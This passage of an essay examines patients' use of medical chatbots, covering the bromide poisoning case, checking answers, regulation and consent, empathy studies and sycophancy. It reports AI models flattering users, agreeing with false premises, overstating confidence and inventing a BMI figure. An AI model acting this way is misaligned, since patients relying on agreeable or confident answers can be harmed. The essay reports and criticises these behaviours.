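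Based on the timing, his doctors think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they never saw the conversation. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so looking up the claim might only have reassured him. He needed to ask whether bromide was safe to eat. A single case can't show how often this happens, and both models are now old.

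According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of use, under which people should not rely on its output as their only source of information. Like Goldberg's advice, this leaves the user to check the answer.

A patient can also open a new session and ask the model to review the first answer. This works well when the new session has a document to check the answer against. Lee and two colleagues gave an example in their 2023 paper on GPT-4 in medicine. GPT-4 had written a note about a consultation and included a body mass index that nobody had mentioned. A separate session, given the transcript and the note, found the made-up figure.

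Without such a document, a second session may simply repeat the mistake. Ramaswamy and colleagues started a new conversation for each version of a case, and ChatGPT Health still underrated the asthma attack 28 times out of 32. If the answers differ, the patient knows something is uncertain but may not know which to believe. In Microsoft Research's first coauthor roundtable, Kohane recalled that he and his colleagues had asked GPT-4 whether a short but otherwise healthy boy should receive growth hormone. Its answer favoured treatment when they told it to act as a paediatric endocrinologist and opposed it when they told it to work for an insurer. Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist, thought the insurer's answer was better, though most parents would probably have trusted the other.

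Asking the model how confident it is doesn't help much either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 96 per cent of their answers, including all 23 that underrated an emergency.

The best check is usually a clinician. When deBronkart was being treated for kidney cancer in 2007, he learned a lot from an online patient group but asked his clinicians before acting on any of it. He recognizes that some patients don't ask because they are afraid of offending their doctor, and that others turn to AI because they can't get an appointment. His own doctor asks patients whether they have found any useful websites, and deBronkart would like doctors to ask about ChatGPT in the same way.

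Some symptoms shouldn't wait for these checks. The Mount Sinai researchers advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state to seek medical care directly. A cautious patient could go further and let a chatbot persuade them to get help but never talk them out of it. But chatbots raise many false alarms. When Greenspun asked GPT-4 about a lump on the head, each detail he added brought more advice to see someone. People may learn to discount such warnings, and even a correct one doesn't always persuade someone to act. The Axios reporter's husband spent a night in severe pain while ChatGPT urged him to go to the emergency room. He waited until morning because he suspected heartburn and didn't want to wake his wife and baby for nothing, and surgeons then removed his gall bladder.

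### The article with David Blumenthal

Goldberg's later proposals would shift some of this checking from patients to institutions. She wrote "Managing Patient Use of Generative Health AI" (December 2024) with David Blumenthal, a former president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation. They use the term "patient AI" for patients' own use of these tools. They call for federal research funding, performance standards, privacy protection and transparency. They also discuss how far the US Constitution allows the government to regulate such tools.

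The First Amendment makes regulation difficult because it protects speech from government restriction. Americans can publish and read books of bad medical advice, and a chatbot's answers may have similar protection. "We don't regulate the availability of information in the United States," Blumenthal told Axios in 2026. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the public has a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they train and restrict their models. R Street Institute's *Overcoming Paternalistic Barriers to Personalized Medicine in the AI Age* applies the same reasoning to health and questions whether some proposed state rules are narrow enough to be lawful. Both are advocacy pieces. However, states already license doctors and let patients sue them over bad advice, and a chatbot's reply about someone's own blood results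 is arguably more like a consultation than a book.

Research funding avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Privacy rules can govern what companies do with medical records without restricting what a chatbot tells people. Mandatory performance standards are more open to legal challenge, especially if a company that failed them had to withdraw its product. Blumenthal suggested to Axios that independent agencies might instead rate how reliable different chatbots are for different purposes.

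A useful standard for patient AI would have to include tests with ordinary people asking questions in their own words. The chatbots in the Oxford-led experiment would have looked excellent at diagnosis if the researchers had given them only complete case descriptions.

Blumenthal and Bakul Patel have also suggested regulating generative AI like a clinician, with required training, tests and performance reports. Lee is sceptical because medical licensing exams don't test whether candidates have common sense or care about life, since both are taken for granted in human beings. In the book, Kohane raised a related doubt about drug-style trials, which normally test one narrow use, whereas people can ask GPT-4 about almost anything.

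### Regulation, consent and advice to relatives

In 2023 Goldberg called for an international AI regulator. In 2025 she told her co-authors that the United States still had no standing regulation of AI in medicine, and said "I just wish somebody would" regulate it. She compared AI with biotechnology in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where people in the industry say the city's early rules on matters such as laboratory waste made the industry's growth possible. She thought rules would help good medical AI spread, but worried that a rule that made sense today would be out of date in six months.

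Kohane agreed that companies and hospitals need more certainty about liability, but he worried that premature rules might focus on the wrong thing or, as he put it, lock down the present. European colleagues had thanked him for a conference on using AI well because discussions in their own countries were only about risk. He wanted health leaders to propose standards themselves and regulators to compare AI with the care people actually get.

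He also proposed MedLog, a record of the AI's version, the data it had and the context of each decision, much like an aircraft's black box. Goldberg thought it sounded great. MedLog could help investigators after a hospital error, but patients' own conversations would be harder to include. Such a record could have helped the doctors in the bromide case, yet collecting everyone's private health chats would conflict with the privacy Goldberg wants for patients.

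Goldberg was much less interested in informed consent. Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist who heads the Hastings Center, had asked why patients should have to approve every AI tool when nobody tells them whether their doctor is tired or out of date. "Totally agree," Goldberg said. "Who cares about informed consent about AI." In a survey, Ravitsky and her colleagues found that people preferred messages written by AI but were less satisfied when told that AI had written them. Ravitsky is more cautious than Goldberg and concluded that clinicians should tell patients for now, because most don't yet expect a message from AI.

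Goldberg advises relatives to keep checking their care with AI, which fits her warning about humans in the loop as long as they take what they find to a clinician. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary phone call, and a correct one could prevent an overdose. The advice fits her warning much less well if they change a dose based on the chatbot's answer alone.

Her support for regulation is also compatible with her dismissal of consent, because rules about testing and privacy apply to companies, whereas consent forms give patients more to read without making a tool any safer. Her dismissal is harder to reconcile with her call for transparency. Patients who don't know that AI wrote their discharge instructions may not look for the kinds of mistake it makes, and may even check the instructions with the same model.

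## Judging GPT-4's apparent empathy towards patients

People who can't check medical advice often judge it by how it sounds. The tone of the replies also made a strong impression on GPT-4's early testers. In the book's opening chapter, Lee writes that despite the model's medical knowledge, he was most affected when a reply made him think about what it means to be a good person.

One of Lee's examples began as an exam question about a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs and blood in her urine after a sore throat. She had a kidney inflammation that can follow a streptococcal infection. Lee asked GPT-4 what the girl, whom he named Sarah, might be feeling, and then what a doctor should say to her. The suggested speech explained the illness simply and added, "It's nothing you did wrong, and it's not contagious."

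The exam question didn't mention blame, but a child might well wonder whether she had caused her illness. Lee had already steered the conversation towards Sarah's feelings, though, and because she was imaginary, nobody learned how a frightened child would take the speech. The reassurance also leaves out that the throat infection that causes the kidney condition is contagious, even though the condition itself isn't.

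Lee told another story on Microsoft Research's podcast. His colleague Greg Moore had a friend with cancer who wanted an experimental immunotherapy instead of the chemotherapy her specialists had planned. Neither side would give way, and the specialists asked Moore to explain their reasoning to her. He asked GPT-4 about the problem and got useful advice on what to say. When he thanked it, GPT-4 replied, "what about you? Are you getting all the support that you need?" and listed some resources. Lee, quoting from memory, described the moment as eerie, awe-inspiring and disturbing.

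Goldberg and Kohane include something similar in their fictional prologue. After the young doctor treats her crashing patient, the voice on her phone tells her, "You are doing your best and your team is with you." She knows that the software isn't sentient, but feels as if a kindly mentor were holding her hand. In both this scene and Moore's story, a doctor receives the comfort. None of the three examples includes a real patient's reaction.

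### Sounding empathetic and feeling empathy

Someone who feels empathy understands what another person is going through and is moved by it. A model can sound empathetic just by using words that such a person might choose, and GPT-4's training text contained many examples of such language.

Goldberg made this distinction in passing on Microsoft Research's podcast in 2025. She said the models were already capable of "very persuasive empathy" when she and her co-authors wrote the book, and began to praise their human qualities before correcting herself to "human imitative qualities". The correction lets her admire how the models behave without claiming that they feel anything. Lee's statement in the book that GPT-4 "can feel empathetic" is more ambiguous, although he adds that it is not a person.

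When Lee asked GPT-4 for its favourite line in a poem, it replied that it had no preferences or emotions. Davinci3 had been reluctant to rewrite the same poem in case doing so showed disrespect. OpenAI's further training had changed how the model described itself, so neither reply is good evidence of what, if anything, it feels.

The difference may not matter much to a patient reading a single message, but it matters more afterwards. A doctor who is worried about Sarah may phone her mother the next day, and only people can keep the promise in the suggested speech to take care of her.

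### The study behind "ten times likelier"

Goldberg told an audience at Countway Library in May 2023 about a study just published in JAMA Internal Medicine. She said evaluators had been ten times more likely to consider GPT's answers empathetic than doctors' answers.

Ayers, Faix and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put each one to ChatGPT in a new session. Licensed health professionals then compared ChatGPT's answer with the physician's without being told who had written which. Three of them judged each pair, for a total of 585 evaluations. Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient's questions* (2023) reports that the evaluators rated 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the physicians', and preferred the chatbot's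 answer 78.6 per cent of the time.

The ratio of almost ten to one is correct, but the gap looks smaller in average scores. The ratio counts only answers rated in the top two of five categories, and hardly any of the physicians' answers were rated that highly. When members of the public later rated a sample of the same answers, the chatbot averaged 3.25 out of 5 and the physicians averaged 2.60.

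Goldberg thought the researchers had used ChatGPT but wasn't sure. They had, and they collected its answers in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the study supports her view of GPT-4 only indirectly.

She also pointed out that the model could write five paragraphs in ten seconds. According to ScienceAlert's *ChatGPT scored higher on a medical quiz than a real human doctor*, the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, with no records to consult or continuing responsibility for the person. The comparison is therefore fair for somebody choosing between Reddit and ChatGPT, but a poor guide to how people's own doctors talk to them.

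The evaluators co-authored the paper and had not asked the questions themselves. They judged the general quality of the information without separately checking each answer for errors.

Ayers and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could draft replies for clinicians to review before patients read them, whereas Goldberg took the result as a hint of what patients would get by using such models directly. Christopher Longhurst of the University of California, San Diego, a co-author, later told Lee that GPT was particularly helpful when a stressed patient had sent a nasty message and a tired clinician felt like sending one back.

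### Later comparisons

Later studies have mostly found the same preference. In a 2025 article in the British Medical Bulletin, Alastair Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots and health professionals. The chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them. But the reviewers warned that the studies used written text, which leaves out tone of voice and body language, and relied largely on raters standing in for patients.

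In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) tested whether people rate an answer differently depending on who they think wrote it. They took 65 of the Reddit questions and asked 1,454 American adults to imagine being the patient. Each person read one question and one answer, which was labelled, sometimes falsely, as written by a physician or a chatbot. The average ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

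| Actual author | Label shown | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

People gave lower ratings to answers they believed came from a chatbot, which matches the drop in Ravitsky's survey. But they still rated the chatbot's answers above the physician's when both were correctly labelled. This supports Goldberg's claim that patients have no problem with how AI communicates, at least in a single written reply.

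Ruben and colleagues also had assistants, who didn't know that AI was involved, score the wording of each answer. The largest difference was that the physicians seemed rushed. The chatbot was also much better at responding to what the person had written. It offered more reassurance too, but that difference was smaller. So part of what people call empathy here may be time and attention. The New York Times' *Empathetic, Available, Cheap* describes a 79-year-old woman who asked her doctor how much protein to eat and got generic advice that included stopping smoking, although she didn't smoke. ChatGPT gave her a daily figure in grams. She had wanted somebody to read her question, and doesn't seem to have been looking for sympathy.

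The experiment left out any answer that asked for more information, because it would have needed a reply. This sensibly kept the comparison simple, but good doctors often show interest by asking another question, and chatbots are not especially good at that.

Newer models do not always sound more empathetic. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to Reddit health questions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Both models did better on empathy than the physicians who replied, but the assessors were significantly more likely to fault GPT-5 than Gemini. How empathetic a chatbot sounds seems to depend partly on how its developer trains it, and may change with the next version.

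*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice about medicines and found that physicians did better than the chatbot, even though the chatbot's answers were more than twice as long. Evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers as AI at least 98 per cent of the time. Hiding the author's name may therefore not stop evaluators from recognising AI answers, and those in the 2023 study could have guessed too. If they reacted like Ruben's participants, guessing would have lowered the chatbot's scores.

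There is less evidence from people rating answers to their own messages, or from patients with the illness in question. Ruben and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people felt more heard by AI's replies than by human ones until they learned who had written them. They also cite a small rheumatology study in which 17 patients rated the chatbot's answers about as highly as the physicians', while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference. These studies measure reactions to a reply, not whether anyone took the right medicine afterwards or went back to the doctor.

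### Popular doctors and good doctors

In 2025, Kohane took issue with Lee over the model's empathy. He said he had learned in medical school that some of the most popular doctors are popular because they are very empathetic, but are not necessarily the best doctors. He thought empathy was potentially "more of a signaled virtue than an actual virtue", which Goldberg called "nicely put".

Empathy still has value despite his objection. Ruben and colleagues point to many studies in which empathetic communication improved patients' experience and health. But a patient can't infer that an answer is correct because it is kind, and people seem to do something close to that. In the experiment with false labels, trust and perceived quality followed the same pattern as empathy, although participants had no independent way to check the advice.

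Warmth is a particular risk for laypeople, who already struggle to notice a missing diagnosis or a wrong dose. A long, considerate answer that acknowledges their fears gives them less reason to seek a second opinion than a curt one with the same error. The specialists in the rheumatology study knew enough to mark an answer down for its content, but most patients don't.

### When the model agrees too readily

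The authors worried about false statements from the start, but they did not foresee sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. "We missed this problem," Lee told his co-authors in 2025. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering.

Their early experience had suggested the opposite. The book opens with Davinci3 scolding Lee for asking it to pretend to be Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's elderly mother. It eventually complied, but objected that the two of them deserved better. Kohane also argued fiercely with it about biology, citing references, and he said these arguments made him trust it more.

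At Countway, Kohane described one such disagreement, over a newborn with ambiguous genitalia. Davinci3 supported its answer with a rare possibility, and he accepted that it might be right, though he still thought his own explanation more probable. After OpenAI's further training, he said, what had felt like a real intellectual colleague had become "a blander augmentation". Goldberg said it had been "kind of lobotomized, which was a little sad". Lee also missed the old version but thought the polite one safer for medicine. The polite version was less likely to insult a patient, but a patient with a mistaken idea about their illness needs some of the resistance that Kohane enjoyed.

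Goldberg was less troubled by sycophancy than her co-authors. She said that much of healthcare is persuading patients to do what their physician knows is best for them, so it seemed worth testing whether a flattering manner was "actually constructive or not". She suspected the answer depended on the patient. Moore had used GPT-4 for this kind of persuasion when he asked it how to talk to his friend.

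Her proposal is reasonable if it concerns tact. In the book's second chapter, Lee gives GPT-4 the transcript of an appointment with Meg, a 20-year-old runner with signs of anorexia who insists that she is fine. GPT-4 drafts her a warm letter that acknowledges her busy training schedule and calls her strong and capable. The letter avoids sycophancy by also telling her plainly that she shows signs of malnutrition and needs help.

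But the clinician in the transcript had already decided what Meg needed. At home there may be no clinician, and the patient alone sets the goal. If Meg asked a chatbot how to lose a few more pounds before a race, an agreeable answer would persuade her to do the wrong thing. So a useful test of Goldberg's idea would have to include patients who want something harmful, and measure what they do after reading the reply as well as how much they like it.

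Experiments on the models give some reason for concern. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4, to write messages based on a false premise. One request was to warn people off Tylenol because of new side effects and recommend acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, and the models could match the two names, but they still complied up to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Refusals rose sharply when the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs. A patient can use this method by asking a chatbot whether the question rests on a mistake.

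Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher tested warmth more directly in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, also from 2025. They trained five models to give warmer answers, and the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. Their mistakes included bad medical advice. This shows that making a model warmer can make it less accurate without anyone intending it. The researchers trained only for warmth, though, so a company may still be able to train for warmth and accuracy together.

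Ibrahim and her colleagues' results are relevant to the question in the last heading of Goldberg's chapter, "Therapeutic AI?" Their warmer models were also more likely than the originals to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.
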